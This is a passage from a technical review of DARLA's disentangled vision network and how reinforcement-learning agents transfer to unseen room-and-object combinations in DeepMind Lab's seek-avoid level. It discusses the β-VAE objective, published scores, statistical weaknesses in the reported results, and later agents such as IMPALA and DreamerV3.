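| Goes by a cue that balloons and cans share | +10 | +10 | +10 |

The original test gives the same score to an agent that avoids only cakes and one that collects only balloons, but the mixed pairs distinguish them. An agent might also do badly because it has never seen the two objects together, so the researchers should run the same mixed pairs in the green room as a control. Every object is familiar in that room, so a poor score there would mean that the new pairing itself causes difficulty.

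Mixed pairs can't expose the agent that relies on a cue shared by balloons and cans, because it gets full marks in every column. To detect it, researchers could train a second group of agents with the values of hats and cans reversed, so that hats earn a point and cans lose one, while balloons and cakes keep their old values. In the pink room, an agent that has learned what each object is worth would now collect hats and score +10 again, while one that relies on the shared cue would still collect cans and score −10. This would do more than any other addition considered here to make a high score convincing, although it doubles the amount of training.

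Researchers could also change the wall colour during an episode. An agent could start in a green room with cans and hats, and the walls could turn pink as it heads for a can. If it has learned to collect cans in general, it should keep going. If it has learned to collect only balloons in pink rooms, it should stop heading for the can, and if it has learned to collect anything except cakes there, it should start picking up hats as well. A sudden change in behaviour would be hard to attribute to the agent's starting position or the layout, because it was heading for the can a moment earlier.

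The researchers should also change the walls from pink to green. If an agent fails with pink walls but starts sorting cans from hats as soon as they turn green, the pink walls probably caused the failure. If it doesn't recover, it may be stuck for some other reason. Agents with a memory might briefly keep following an old route after a change, so the researchers would need to watch for more than a second or two. If changing the walls mid-episode is impractical, running the same layout once with green walls and once with pink would give much of the same information.

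## What did the original 2017 experiment find?

DARLA (DisentAngled Representation Learning Agent), which Higgins and colleagues built for this test, collected far more cans than hats in the pink room. It averaged between 10 and 20 points per episode there, depending on the learning algorithm, while the same algorithms without its vision network averaged about 5 at best. A disentangled representation is an internal code in which separate units, or groups of units, track separate factors of variation, such as wall colour and object type. In an entangled one, single units respond to several factors at once. Higgins and colleagues credit DARLA's success to disentanglement, but their results only partly support this, because some agents with entangled vision also did fairly well.

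DARLA learns to see in a first stage without reward and to act in a second, before its test in the pink room.

### Learning to see

In DARLA's vision network, an encoder learns to compress each camera frame into a short code, and a decoder learns to rebuild the frame from that code. Higgins, Matthey and colleagues introduced the design in *β-VAE* (2017).

The code has 32 units. For each frame, the encoder gives every unit a mean μ and a spread σ, and the decoder receives a number drawn at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread. Training maximises

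L = E[log p(x | z)] − β × D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

Here x is the frame, z is the code, and q(z | x) is the set of bell curves the encoder produces for that frame. In the first term, which rewards accurate rebuilding, p(x | z) is the probability the decoder assigns to the original pixels given only the code, and E is the average over the random draws.

The second term is a penalty for using the code. p(z) is a fixed reference, a bell curve with mean 0 and spread 1 for every unit. D_KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the encoder's curves depart from that reference. For one unit it equals

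½(μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

A unit with μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every frame costs nothing, and it also tells the decoder nothing. Suppose another unit has a mean of +1 for pink walls and −1 for green walls, with a spread of 0.5. The decoder can then nearly always tell the two colours apart, at a cost of about 0.82 nats per frame. (A nat is a unit of information equal to about 1.44 bits.)

Higgins, Matthey and colleagues derive the number β from a constrained problem, in which the network must rebuild the frames as well as possible while keeping D_KL below some ceiling ε. The usual way to solve such a problem is to replace the ceiling with a penalty on D_KL, and β is the penalty per nat. With β = 1, the formula is that of an ordinary variational autoencoder (VAE). A higher β forces the network to rebuild the frames from less information.

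Burgess, Higgins and colleagues (2018), in *Understanding disentangling in β-VAE*, suggest that a tighter limit on information separates wall colour from object type because some factors help much more than others in redrawing the picture. Wall colour might need a precise signal and the size of an object only a rough one. Each unit has a single spread for a given frame, so a unit that mixed the two factors could not easily give each the precision it needs. Separate units would therefore use the limited information more efficiently. This hypothesis has some experimental support, but the factors the network finds may not be the ones a person would name.

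### Why the objects disappeared

When Higgins and colleagues used this formula in DeepMind Lab with β high enough to separate the factors, the network reconstructed the rooms without the objects. Its code was therefore useless to an agent that had to seek some objects and avoid others.

The objects vanished because they are small. In a made-up example, a hat covers 100 pixels of a frame and the walls cover 4,000, and each pixel drawn in the wrong colour lowers the reconstruction term by 0.1. Encoding the wall colour then raises that term by 400, while encoding the object type raises it by 10. If each two-way distinction carries a penalty of 0.82 nats, the penalty is 0.82 for the wall colour and 1.64 for the choice among four objects.

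| | Gain in reconstruction | Penalty at β = 1 | Penalty at β = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wall colour | 400 | 0.82 | 16.4 |
| Object type | 10 | 1.64 | 32.8 |

At β = 1, both are worth encoding, but at β = 20 the network does better by leaving out the object type, even though the whole task depends on it.

Burgess and colleagues observed this ordering in a simpler setting. They trained a model to redraw white shapes on a black background while slowly raising the amount of information it could use. Below about 5 nats, the model encoded only position. It began to encode size at around 6 nats. Its pictures had the right shape by 15.4 nats and the right rotation by 23.8. Shape came later than position and size because drawing a shape in the wrong place gets more pixels wrong than drawing the wrong shape in the right place. *A Closer Look at Disentangling in β-VAE* (2019) proves the general trade-off,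 in which a higher β makes the units more independent and the reconstruction worse.

Higgins and colleagues solved the problem by changing what counts as a good reconstruction. They first trained a second network, a denoising autoencoder, on frames from the reward-free rooms. They blacked out a random rectangle in each frame, and the network learned to restore the original. To fill in a missing patch, a network has to pick up some regularities about what rooms and objects look like. They then froze this network and used it to compare pictures. The new objective is

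L = −E‖J(x̂) − J(x)‖² − β × D_KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

where x̂ is the rebuilt frame and J turns a picture into the values of one of the frozen network's layers. The vision network now loses points when the features of the rebuilt frame differ from those of the original. A missing hat can change those features a good deal even if it changes few pixels. The choice was largely empirical: other researchers had compared features taken from other kinds of network, and Higgins and colleagues report that the denoising autoencoder worked best in practice.

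The change also means that β now balances the penalty against an error measured in arbitrary feature units, so β = 1 no longer produces an ordinary VAE. For DeepMind Lab, Higgins and colleagues used β = 1 for the disentangled network and β = 0.1 for an entangled one.

The researchers chose β by eye. They took the code for a frame, changed one unit at a time, and looked at the pictures the decoder produced. In the disentangled network, one unit changed the room and others changed the type of object, its distance or its rotation. In the entangled network, each unit changed both the room and the objects. This method has the advantage of using no scores from the pink room, but it depends on someone's judgement about which pictures look cleanest.

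The choice of β can matter a lot. In *Domain Adaptation In Reinforcement Learning Via Latent Unified State Representation*, Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2021) rebuilt DARLA for a car-racing game and tested it on versions with altered colours. On one version, DARLA kept 30% of its original score with β at 10, 96% with β at 30 and 27% with β at 100.

### Learning to act

With the vision network frozen, Higgins and colleagues trained agents for reward using three quite different learning algorithms.

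DQN (deep Q-network) estimates the future reward from each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. It learns from stored past experience. DARLA's version received the codes of the last four frames, 256 numbers in all, and passed them through two layers of 512 units to produce this estimate for each of the eight actions.

A3C, or asynchronous advantage actor-critic, runs several copies of the game at once (16 in this experiment) and updates its policy directly from current play in those copies. It has a memory and receives its last action and reward as inputs.

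Episodic control is closer to a notebook. It stores the best return it has ever had from each action in each state. In a new state s, it averages the stored values Q for the k most similar states s₁ to s_k:

Q̂(s, a) = (1/k) × [Q(s₁, a) + … + Q(s_k, a)]

Higgins and colleagues used k = 10. The code affects transfer by determining which stored views are nearest. When the agent faces a can against a pink wall, a good code should place that view near the stored views of cans against green walls. If wall colour dominates the code, the nearest memories may be views of cakes and balloons in the pink room, which contain no information about cans.

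Each algorithm also ran with other kinds of vision. The plain agents learned to see from reward alone. The entangled version of DARLA was trained in the same stages, but with β set to 0.1. The autoencoder version used a denoising autoencoder with the same layers but no random draws. A fine-tuned version started with DARLA's disentangled network, whose weights could then change during training for reward.

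The experiment also included UNREAL, an A3C agent with extra training tasks that need no additional reward. It learns to change the pixels in parts of its view as much as possible, predict the next reward from recent frames, and re-estimate the value of past situations.

### Scores in the pink room

These are the average rewards per episode with hats and cans in the pink room, with the spreads that Higgins and colleagues give:

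| Agent | DQN | A3C | Episodic control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 1.86 ± 3.91 | 5.32 ± 3.36 | −0.41 ± 4.21 |
| UNREAL | Not tested | 4.13 ± 3.95 | Not tested |
| Autoencoder vision | 7.83 ± 4.47 | 6.74 ± 2.81 | 5.59 ± 3.37 |
| Entangled vision | 3.45 ± 4.47 | 15.66 ± 5.19 | 5.69 ± 3.73 |
| DARLA | 10.25 ± 5.46 | 19.70 ± 5.43 | 11.41 ± 3.52 |
| DARLA, fine-tuned | 13.36 ± 5.80 | 1.40 ± 2.16 | Not tested |

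An average of 19.7 implies that the room held at least 20 good objects, so an agent that picked up everything would average about 0.95. The plain DQN and episodic control agents scored close to that. The spread of 4.21 for episodic control rules out the unlikely explanation that its score was near zero because half the agents collected all the cans and half collected all the hats. In that case, the spread would have been about 20.

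The plain A3C agent learned something that carried over to the held-out combinations, though its score of 5.32 is far below 20. UNREAL's extra training tasks didn't improve on this. Higgins and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from unrewarded frames is not enough, and that the kind of representation matters. But UNREAL practised only in the training combinations, so unlike DARLA's vision network, it never saw a hat or a can against a pink wall.

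DARLA beat the plain agent with all three algorithms, which is a good sign because they learn in such different ways. The paper's headline figure is a median improvement of 270.3% in the target domain. This is exactly the A3C result, (19.70 − 5.32) / 5.32, and it is the median of the five comparisons with plain agents (three from DeepMind Lab and two from the robot arm) if the episodic control result counts as a large improvement. The plain episodic control agent scored −0.41, and a percentage change from a negative score is meaningless, so the raw scores are a better guide.

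The comparison with plain agents is also the most flattering one available. Against the entangled A3C agent, DARLA's improvement is 26%. That agent differs from DARLA mainly in β, so it is a much better control for the claim about disentanglement. For each algorithm, it is possible to work out how much of the distance between the plain agent and DARLA the better control covers:

| Algorithm | Better control | Share of DARLA's improvement |
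|---|---|---|
| DQN | Autoencoder vision | 71% |
| A3C | Entangled vision | 72% |
| Episodic control | Entangled vision | 52% |

So an agent could get at least half of the benefit without a disentangled code. Those controls share several features with DARLA that the plain agents lack, including frozen vision and earlier exposure to every object in every room. Disentanglement seems to add some benefit beyond this, but how much depends on the algorithm and the control. With DQN, the entangled agent scored only 3.45, while with A3C the autoencoder agent gained little. Higgins and colleagues don't explain why the weaker control differs between the two algorithms.

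DARLA did better in these comparisons despite using less information. In DeepMind Lab, its vision network used 20 of its 32 units, while both controls used all 32.

The agents ranked in a similar order on the robot arm task, but the differences were smaller. After moving to a simulation with new colours and camera angles, DARLA scored 100.85 and a plain A3C agent scored 97.64. On the real arm, DARLA scored 108.2, the autoencoder version 100.72, the plain agent 94.56 and the entangled version 59.99.

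### The fine-tuned agents

With DQN, the fine-tuned agent scored highest, at 13.36 against DARLA's 10.25. With A3C, fine-tuning lowered the score to 1.4, worse than a plain agent without DARLA's vision system.

Higgins and colleagues attribute the A3C result to overfitting. In their account, once reward could change the vision network, the network adapted to the training rooms despite its good initial weights. That is plausible, but DQN should then have overfitted too. They point out that A3C learns from its current behaviour and DQN from stored experience, call the effect curious, and leave it for later work.

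Freezing the vision network was unnecessary, at least for DQN. The experiment did not include a fine-tuned agent that started from the entangled network. If that agent had also scored around 13, the benefit would have come from pre-training in general, but if it had stayed near 3, a disentangled start would look important even when fine-tuning can change it.

### How firm are the differences?

The note under the results says that DARLA is "significantly different from all baselines", with p < 0.01. It does not say "better than", and the fine-tuned DQN agent is presumably one of the significant differences. Higgins and colleagues used Welch's t-test, which divides the difference between two averages by its estimated error:

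t = (m₁ − m₂) / √(s₁²/N₁ + s₂²/N₂)

Here m is an average, s a standard deviation and N the number of measurements. The paper gives N as between 60 and 150 but doesn't define a measurement. Each training curve comes from 20 random seeds, meaning 20 separately trained agents. Some of the 60 to 150 measurements may therefore be repeated tests of the same agent, which are much better evidence about that agent than about what another training run would produce.

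We can check how much this matters if we assume that the listed spreads are standard deviations and that agents differ from one another by about that much. The spreads can't be standard errors, because the difference between DARLA and the entangled A3C agent would then be far from significant. For samples of these sizes, t has to be about 2.6 or 2.7 to reach p < 0.01.

| DARLA compared with | t if N = 60 | t if N = 20 |
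|---|---|---|
| DQN, autoencoder vision | 2.7 | 1.5 |
| A3C, entangled vision | 4.2 | 2.4 |
| Episodic control, entangled vision | 8.6 | 5.0 |

With 20 independent agents, DARLA's advantage over the best control would still pass the paper's own threshold only for episodic control. The argument about disentanglement depends on this comparison, which is less secure for DQN and A3C. DARLA's advantage over the plain agents is large enough to hold either way.

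### The missing generalisation gap

Higgins and colleagues list scores only for the pink room. They plot the scores from the training combinations as learning curves, without giving final values, so a reader can't calculate the generalisation gap precisely.

Higgins and colleagues describe training curves in which agents that could adjust their vision ended up higher, while DARLA, with its frozen network, was on the order of 20% lower. They call this "arguably a worthwhile sacrifice", but that depends on how often the agent will meet a new combination. If the plain A3C agent scored 25 in the training rooms and DARLA 20, for example, DARLA would score 5 points lower in every familiar room and about 14 higher in every unfamiliar one. It would then score higher overall only if more than roughly a quarter of the rooms were unfamiliar.

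The curves also complicate the comparison with the controls. DARLA learned the training task faster than the entangled and autoencoder versions and reached a higher final score. Higgins and colleagues present this as a further benefit of disentanglement, and it may well be one, but an agent that is better at the task will tend to score higher in every room. If the entangled A3C agent had scored 16 in training and 15.66 in the pink room, it would have transferred almost perfectly despite being worse at the task. That training score is invented, and the real one might show a large gap. Without the real training scores, DARLA's higher score in the pink room shows that it performs better there than the entangled agent, but not that it generalises better.

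Scores from different algorithms aren't comparable either. The A3C curves run to about 16 million steps and the others to about 5 million.

### What the vision network had already seen

The vision network's training images showed hats and cans separately in the pink room, but never together. The abstract of the DARLA paper describes the agent as robust "even with no access to the target domain", which is true only in the narrow sense that this combination was missing from the training images. The other objects in the room hardly matter when telling a can from a hat against a pink wall, so training had already covered most of the visual skills the test requires.

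Higgins and colleagues reply that the entangled and autoencoder versions learned from the same frames and did worse. This shows that exposure can't explain why DARLA beat those two controls, but it may still explain a large part of the difference between DARLA and the plain agents. To test that, they would have needed a control β-VAE trained only on frames from the three rewarded combinations. They chose a wider set of frames to keep the network from linking hats with green walls, but that link is the difficulty the pink room is supposed to test.

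Caudéran, Boeshertz and colleagues (2023), in *Zero-Shot Transfer in Imitation Learning*, come closer to this missing control. Their agent balances a pole on a moving cart using camera images. They trained a vision model related to the β-VAE only on frames from the source domain, trained the agent to imitate an expert there, and then tested it on a combination of colours it had never seen. It scored the maximum of 500 in all 20 test episodes. An agent without this vision model scored 55.1, and a random agent scored 21.42.

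So a vision network doesn't always need to be trained on the new combination beforehand. But this result is hard to apply to the pink room. Colour doesn't affect how to balance a pole, whereas a seek-avoid agent has to recognise an object and recall its value. The two agents also learned differently, one by imitation and the other from reward, so the vision network may not fully explain the result. With an entirely new background colour, the pole-balancing agent's score dropped to 325.5.

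Xing and colleagues separated the effect of exposure more directly, because they tested DARLA on some versions of their racing game that had supplied frames for the vision stage and on others that had not. These are the shares of its original score that it kept with β at 30, the setting that did best on colour changes:

| Change to the game | Frames in the vision stage? | Share of score kept |
|---|---|---|
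| New colours, first version | Yes | 98% |
| New colours, second version | Yes | 96% |
| New colours and pattern, first version | Yes | Below zero |
| New colours and pattern, second version | Yes | Below zero |
| New background colour | No | 95% |
| All the changes combined | No | Below zero |

Exposure was not enough when the pictures contained a new pattern, such as a red blob in a fixed place, and was not needed when only the background colour was new. Xing and colleagues suggest that DARLA's code still contains the irrelevant features, so a policy trained where those features never vary can learn to depend on them. In the seek-avoid task, the agent at least sees both wall colours while learning from reward.

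Frames gathered in advance can also leave gaps. Batra and Sukhatme (2024) point out in *Zero-Shot Generalization of Vision-Based RL Without Data Augmentation* that an agent acting at random may never reach many of the situations a skilled agent will face. Even in a small room, Higgins and colleagues needed their wall-avoiding agent to gather useful frames.

### Does more disentanglement go with better transfer?

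To test their explanation more directly, Higgins and colleagues trained a series of vision networks with different values of β. They scored each network for disentanglement and measured how well an episodic control agent using that network did in the pink room. The disentanglement score was correlated with the agent's performance (r = 0.6, p < 0.001). Squaring r gives 0.36, so differences in the score account for about a third of the variation in performance.

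To compute the score, the trained vision network encodes rooms that contain a single type of object. Simple linear classifiers learn to identify the room and the object from this code, using only some of the eight combinations of room and object. The score is their accuracy on the remaining combinations. In the paper's example, each object appears in only one of the two rooms during the classifiers' training. This links room and object as closely as the oranges and apples in the paper's illustration, so the split is harsher than the one the agent faces.

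Both sides of the correlation therefore come from a held-out combination test on the same code. One test measures whether a linear classifier can still identify a can when the wall changes, and the other measures whether an agent can still collect it. A network that does well on the first ought to do fairly well on the second, whether or not its units match separate factors, so the correlation is weaker evidence than it seems that disentanglement causes transfer. It is still useful in practice, because the classifier test uses labelled pictures, is easier to run than the agent test, and predicts part of its result.

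Higgins and colleagues anticipate some of this. They acknowledge that the score captures only what a linear classifier can read, and only for rooms and objects, but say that it agreed closely with their inspection of the decoder's pictures. They show three examples, in which they changed the unit for the room's background:

| Score | What changed in the picture |
|---|---|
| 0.457 | Very little apart from the background |
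| 0.196 | The background and the type of object |
| 0.065 | The background and the shape of a hat, with other objects appearing |

The examples fit, but there are only three, and Higgins and colleagues give no figure for the agreement across the whole series. Changing β also affects more than how separate the factors are. It alters how much information the code holds and how well the network can rebuild a frame, and any of these could affect an agent's performance. *DAVA* (2023) cites two later studies that found no benefit from disentanglement outside the training distribution.

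Higgins, Matthey and colleagues had already described a more independent measure in the β-VAE paper. They generate pairs of pictures that share one factor, such as size, and differ at random in everything else. They average the differences between the two codes over many pairs, then train a linear classifier to identify the shared factor from that average. If size has its own units, those units barely differ between pictures of the same size, so the classifier can easily identify the factor. The classifier can train on every combination of factors, so a high score doesn't depend on generalising to new combinations. DeepMind Lab's scripts could have supplied the labelled pictures, and a correlation between this measure and the scores in the pink room would have been much more persuasive.

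## How have later agents scored on the public version of the task?

Most published scores on rooms_collect_good_objects, the public seek-avoid level, are between 9 and 10 out of a possible 10. The task would be close to solved if all those agents had trained only in the training rooms, but it is often unclear whether they did, because researchers usually treat the level as one of the 30 in DMLab-30 and care mainly about the average across all of them.

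### Scoring against human and random play

Espeholt, Soyer and colleagues (2018) reported the first scores on the suite in *IMPALA*, using a new agent of the same name. IMPALA runs many copies of the game at once and sends their experience to a central learner. The researchers trained a separate "expert" agent for each of the 30 levels, and also a single agent, with one set of weights, for all of them. The single agent was not told which level it was in.

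A plain average of points would make little sense here, since a human scores 10 in the seek-avoid level and about 390 in one of the language levels. Espeholt and colleagues therefore measure how far the agent gets from random play towards human play, cap the result at 100% and average over the N levels:

average = (1/N) × Σ min[1, (s − r)/(h − r)]

Here s is the agent's score on a level, r the score of random play and h the human score. The cap stops an agent from making up for levels it can't do by playing others far better than a person. It has no effect on the seek-avoid level, where the human score is already the maximum.

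| Player | Score on the test version, 2018 | Human-normalised score |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.0 | 100% |
| Random play | 0.1 | 0% |
| IMPALA expert, this level only | 9.0 | (9.0 − 0.1)/(10.0 − 0.1) = 90% |
| One IMPALA agent for all 30 levels | 5.8 | (5.8 − 0.1)/(10.0 − 0.1) = 58% |

If both agents always collected ten objects, the expert picked up one bad object every two episodes, while the shared agent picked up about two per episode.

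These are also the clearest held-out scores for the level, because Espeholt and colleagues ran the agents on the test version for 500 episodes and charted the training scores separately. Their score table doesn't list a training budget for either agent.

### Does the 5.8 show a failure to generalise?

The shared agent's low score might reflect the new combinations of room and object, but the agent could equally have been mediocre in the training rooms. It did even worse relative to its expert on a level where agents search a large fixed outdoor map, reaching 29% of the human score while the expert reached 94%. That level has no separate test version, so sharing one network among 30 tasks can cause a large drop even without new combinations.

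The seek-avoid level also has the lowest human score in the suite. A network that has to play every level may gain more from improving at levels where hundreds of points are available, although this is a guess.

Espeholt and colleagues also changed the rewards during training. The learner received

0.3 × min(tanh(r), 0) + 5.0 × max(tanh(r), 0)

where r is the game's own reward and tanh squeezes large values towards 1 or −1. A good object then counts for about +3.8 and a bad one for about −0.23, so the penalty is roughly one seventeenth of the gain. An agent trained this way has less reason to steer round a bad object, though it still loses one of its ten places by collecting it. The experts trained with the same altered rewards and scored 9.0, so this can't explain the shared agent's result by itself.

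### Later scores

*Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, which first appeared in 2023 and later in *Nature*, introduced an agent called DreamerV3. The agent learns a world model, a network that predicts the results of its actions, and improves its policy on imagined sequences of play. The paper compares DreamerV3 with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), a standard method that limits how far the policy can move in one update, and with IMPALA and R2D2+, the second of which has a memory and learns from stored experience. The IMPALA and R2D2+ scores come from runs that Kapturowski and colleagues presented in 2018.

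| Agent | Year of the work | Training steps | Score on this level | Human-normalised | Average over the suite |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R2D2+ | 2018 | 10 billion | 9.9 | 99% | 85.4% |
| IMPALA | 2018 | 10 billion | 10.0 | 100% | 85.1% |
| IMPALA | 2018 | 1 billion | 9.9 | 99% | 66.3% |
| IMPALA | 2018 | 100 million | 9.3 | 93% | 31.0% |
| PPO | 2023 | 100 million | 9.7 | 97% | 35.9% |
| DreamerV3 | 2023 | 100 million | 9.9 | 99% | 71.4% |

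The row for this level is labelled with the test version's name for every agent. The human-normalised figures here are calculated from the 2018 reference scores.

DreamerV3 matched IMPALA's 9.9 with a tenth of the training, but there was little left to gain.

Guo, Avila Pires and colleagues (2020), in *Bootstrap Latent-Predictive Representations for Multitask Reinforcement Learning*, returned to a single agent for all 30 levels. They started from a later version of IMPALA and added different side tasks meant to improve its internal representations. Their own method, PBL, trains the agent to predict encodings of its future observations. Each agent trained on 10 billion frames in total, or about 330 million per level if divided equally.

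On this level, the agent without a side task reached 95.0% of the human score, and the four agents with one reached between 95.7% and 96.6%. All five scored about 9.5 to 9.7 points, and the gap between the lowest and highest is equivalent to collecting one extra bad object about every 13 episodes. On the large outdoor map, by contrast, the agent with the previously standard side task reached 39.4%, and the agent with PBL reached 93.3%.

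One network can apparently learn the seek-avoid level alongside 29 others, so the 5.8 from 2018 looks more like a weakness of that agent than a limit of shared training. The newer agents had a larger memory, a different optimiser and PopArt, a method that adjusts for differences in reward size between levels. Any of these might have helped. The two scores may not measure the same thing, because Guo and colleagues averaged returns over the last 500 million frames of training, while Espeholt and colleagues ran a separate test.

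*Multi-task Deep Reinforcement Learning with PopArt* (2018) describes a procedure better suited to measuring transfer. The researchers froze the final policy and ran it for 500 episodes on each level, because average scores in DeepMind Lab vary a good deal. They present the results for each level as bar charts, so there is no exact number to compare with the others.

In *Next Embedding Prediction Makes World Models Stronger*, Bredis, Balagansky and colleagues (2026) trained a relative of DreamerV3 on four of the suite's "rooms" levels for 50 million steps, with five runs per agent. Their agent predicts an encoding of the next frame instead of redrawing the current one, and it scored well above a DreamerV3 agent of the same size. They also trained a separate decoder to draw pictures from the agents' internal states. In these pictures, the objects that mattered to the task stayed visible with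 the new method but appeared and faded with DreamerV3, which would be a serious weakness in a task about telling objects apart. But Bredis and colleagues chose levels that demand memory and navigation, and they plot returns over the course of training, which doesn't measure transfer to a held-out combination.

### Why most of these scores can't give a generalisation gap

None of the tables above gives both a training score and a held-out score for this level. Espeholt and colleagues come closest, but their training scores appear only in a chart.

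A test score does put a limit on the gap, since no agent can score more than 10 in the training rooms:

gap ≤ 10 − test score

The gap is then at most 1.0 for the 2018 expert and at most 4.2 for the shared agent. It would be at most 0.1 for DreamerV3, whatever its training score. A near-perfect test score is therefore strong evidence of transfer, provided the agent never trained on the test version.

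It is unclear whether the later results meet that condition. *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* doesn't specify which version the agents trained on. Its R2D2+ and IMPALA scores come from learning curves, which usually track an agent on the level where it is training. Guo and colleagues use the test version's name for returns collected during training, and they describe no separate evaluation. Their agents may have trained in the test rooms, the scores may come from the training rooms under the wrong name, or the researchers may have run a test alongside the training without describing it.

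If the agents trained only on the training version, even PPO transferred almost perfectly, without the reward-free training that DARLA had. The plain A3C agent did far worse in 2017, but it trained for only about 16 million steps, and a much longer run might close most of the difference. If the agents trained on the test version, their scores show only that they can learn to tell four types of object apart with practice. DreamerV3's code is public, so readers can check which version it trained on before relying on its score of 9.9.

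The suite average can't show how an agent did on the seek-avoid level, because each level contributes only a thirtieth of it. An agent that went from a perfect score to random play on that level would lose only 3.3 percentage points from its average. In Espeholt and colleagues' results, the experts scored 90% on the level and the shared agent scored 58%, a drop that lowered the average by about 1.1 points. The average still rose from 44.5% to 49.4%, partly because of large gains on the language and laser-tag levels.

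IMPALA's average after 100 million steps was only 31.0%, although it had nearly mastered this level. So a researcher interested in held-out combinations has to look up this level's individual score.

### Refining the agent's estimate while it plays

In *When in Doubt, Think Slow*, Benfeghoul, Guo and colleagues (2024) used the level to test whether extra computation when choosing an action could help an already trained DreamerV3 agent. This matters for new combinations of rooms and objects because an agent in an unfamiliar room can't rely on its usual quick interpretation of a frame.

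DreamerV3 represents its situation with a memory state h and a code z for the current frame, which an encoder normally produces in a single pass. Benfeghoul and colleagues add a loop before each action. The agent simulates a few short futures from its current state, measures how uncertain its world model is along them, and shifts h slightly to reduce that uncertainty. It then recomputes z and repeats the process. The network's weights stay fixed, and a penalty discourages the revised code from moving too far from the original.

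One of their measures of uncertainty is

L = (1/λ) × Σ D_KL(q(z | h, x̂) ‖ p(z | h))

The sum runs over the λ steps of an imagined future. At each step, p is the model's prediction of the code before it has a frame, and q is its estimate once it has one. The agent has no real future frames, so it uses x̂, a frame produced by its decoder. L is small when the imagined frames don't change the model's estimates much. A second measure uses the disagreement among several networks that predict the same code, and a third uses the entropy of the prediction, or how spread out it is.

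Benfeghoul and colleagues ran 100 episodes per condition, with agents at different stages of training. To reduce noise, both the ordinary and the refined agents always took their most probable action. On the seek-avoid level, the first two measures made reconstructions of the camera picture more accurate at most stages. They raised the task score only for agents with 2.5 million training steps or fewer, a fortieth of DreamerV3's training steps in the table above. The entropy measure produced no significant improvement at any stage from 100,000 to 30 million steps.

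The gains may be somewhat overstated. For each measure, Benfeghoul and colleagues show the length of imagined future that gave the best significant improvement, and discuss results for lengths of 1, 3, 8 and 16. If each comparison had a 5% chance of showing a false improvement, four independent comparisons would have a 19% chance of showing at least one. But two measures helped the less trained agents, which makes pure luck less likely.

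They conclude that the method helps most in unfamiliar settings, but their evidence concerns agents with little training and episodes that went badly. In a separate 3D task, they replayed episodes from identical starting positions. In the 4% where the ordinary agent scored below zero, it averaged −0.20 and the refined agents about 0.6. Over all episodes, the ordinary agent averaged 0.68 and the refined agents 0.66 and 0.67. This is roughly what one would expect if the refinement merely sent the agent along a different route, because almost any change would bring the score in the ordinary agent's worst episodes back towards the average. A control with small random changes to h would show whether the direction of the refinement matters.

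Their main results compare refined and ordinary agents on the same level, so they don't show whether refinement narrows the gap between the training rooms and the held-out ones. A simple test would be to train DreamerV3 on the training version only, then run it with and without refinement on both versions. If refinement raised the score equally on both, it would have made the agent better at the task without improving its transfer.

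More computation could raise or lower the agent's score. It might help the agent recognise a can that its encoder had represented poorly against pink walls. But the method favours states whose futures are predictable under the world model, and in the 2017 split the model would have learned that pink rooms contain cakes and balloons. Refinement could then make the agent mistake a hat it was uncertain about in a pink room for a balloon and collect the hat.

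## Is it the separation of factors in the representation that produces the transfer?

Higgins and colleagues attribute DARLA's success in the pink room to a vision network that represents the room and the object in separate units. A policy that reads this representation can ignore the units for the room and treat a can against pink walls like any other can, which it has already learned to collect.

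The argument depends on two conditions. First, the encoder must give the right code for a can in a pink room, even if it has never seen one there. Second, the policy must learn to ignore the room units, although it can earn full reward in training without doing so. Researchers have since tested both conditions, mostly with image models and simulated robots, and the results support the claim less than one might expect.

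### What separate units make possible

Suppose the code has one unit for wall colour, which is 1 for pink and 0 for green, and one unit for each of the four object types. A very simple policy could estimate what an object is worth with a sum:

value = a + b × pink + c_object

In training, a balloon is worth 1 point in both rooms, so b has to be 0. A can is worth 1 point in the green room, so the sum gives it 1 point in the pink room as well. This policy transfers perfectly because the cakes and balloons appear in both rooms.

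A neural network can also learn a correction for particular pairs of room and object:

value = a + b × pink + c_object + d_object × pink

When b is 0, training fixes d at 0 for cakes and balloons but doesn't constrain it for hats and cans, where it could take any value. If d is −2 for cans and +2 for hats, the agent will collect hats in the pink room and avoid cans, even though its code separates the factors perfectly. In practice d may well stay small, since no reward directly pushes it away from its starting value, but that depends on the policy network and how it learns, not on the code. DARLA's DQN policy was easily large enough to learn such corrections.

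The simple sum only needs a code from which weighted sums can recover the room and the object, so it doesn't strictly need separate units either. For example, one unit could hold the wall colour plus the object signal, and another the wall colour minus the object signal. Both units would respond to both factors, but a policy that can weight them freely would undo the mixing and arrive at the same values.

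### Can an encoder handle a new combination?

Researchers can test the first condition on image models, without an agent. In *The Role of Disentanglement in Generalisation*, Montero, Ludwig and colleagues (2021) trained variational autoencoders on simple pictures with some combinations of factors left out, then tested whether the models could reconstruct the missing pictures. Each picture in dSprites, one of their two datasets, shows a white shape on a black background. The pictures vary in shape, size, rotation, and horizontal and vertical position.

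The easiest test left out one of 243 narrow combinations of all five factors: smallish ellipses in one corner, within a certain range of rotations. A harder test left out every square in the right half of the picture, whatever its size or rotation, but kept squares on the left and other shapes on the right. In the hardest, which tests extrapolation, no shape appeared on the right during training.

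The study compared ordinary autoencoders with two kinds designed to disentangle, at several strengths. All of them reconstructed the held-out ellipses, and none reconstructed the held-out squares. The degree of disentanglement changed only the type of mistake. Entangled models tended to draw a blob in the right place, while more disentangled ones drew a familiar shape there instead of the square.

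Simply copying a picture might not give a model enough reason to learn how factors combine. Montero and colleagues therefore added a task in which the model had to change one property of a picture to match a second picture, for example by giving it the second picture's shape. The errors below are negative log-likelihoods, so lower is better:

| Left out of training | Disentanglement score | Error on training pictures | Error on left-out pictures |
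|---|---|---|---|
| One narrow combination | 0.96 | 36.57 | 13.74 |
| A whole range of combinations | 0.71 | 50.10 | 346.10 |
| Some values altogether | 0.82 | 31.73 | 19,138.82 |

For an agent that trains only on the rewarded rooms, the pink room resembles the missing squares. Every view of a hat or can against pink walls is new, whatever the distance or angle. DARLA had an easier problem, because its vision network had already trained on images of hats and cans separately in the pink room. An encoder could pass that test without any general ability to recombine factors.

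These experiments evaluate a model by the images it generates, but an agent doesn't generate images. Montero and colleagues found that a decoder failed on the harder tests even when they gave it the true factor values as its code. The encoders may therefore have represented the new images correctly, with the errors arising only in the decoder.

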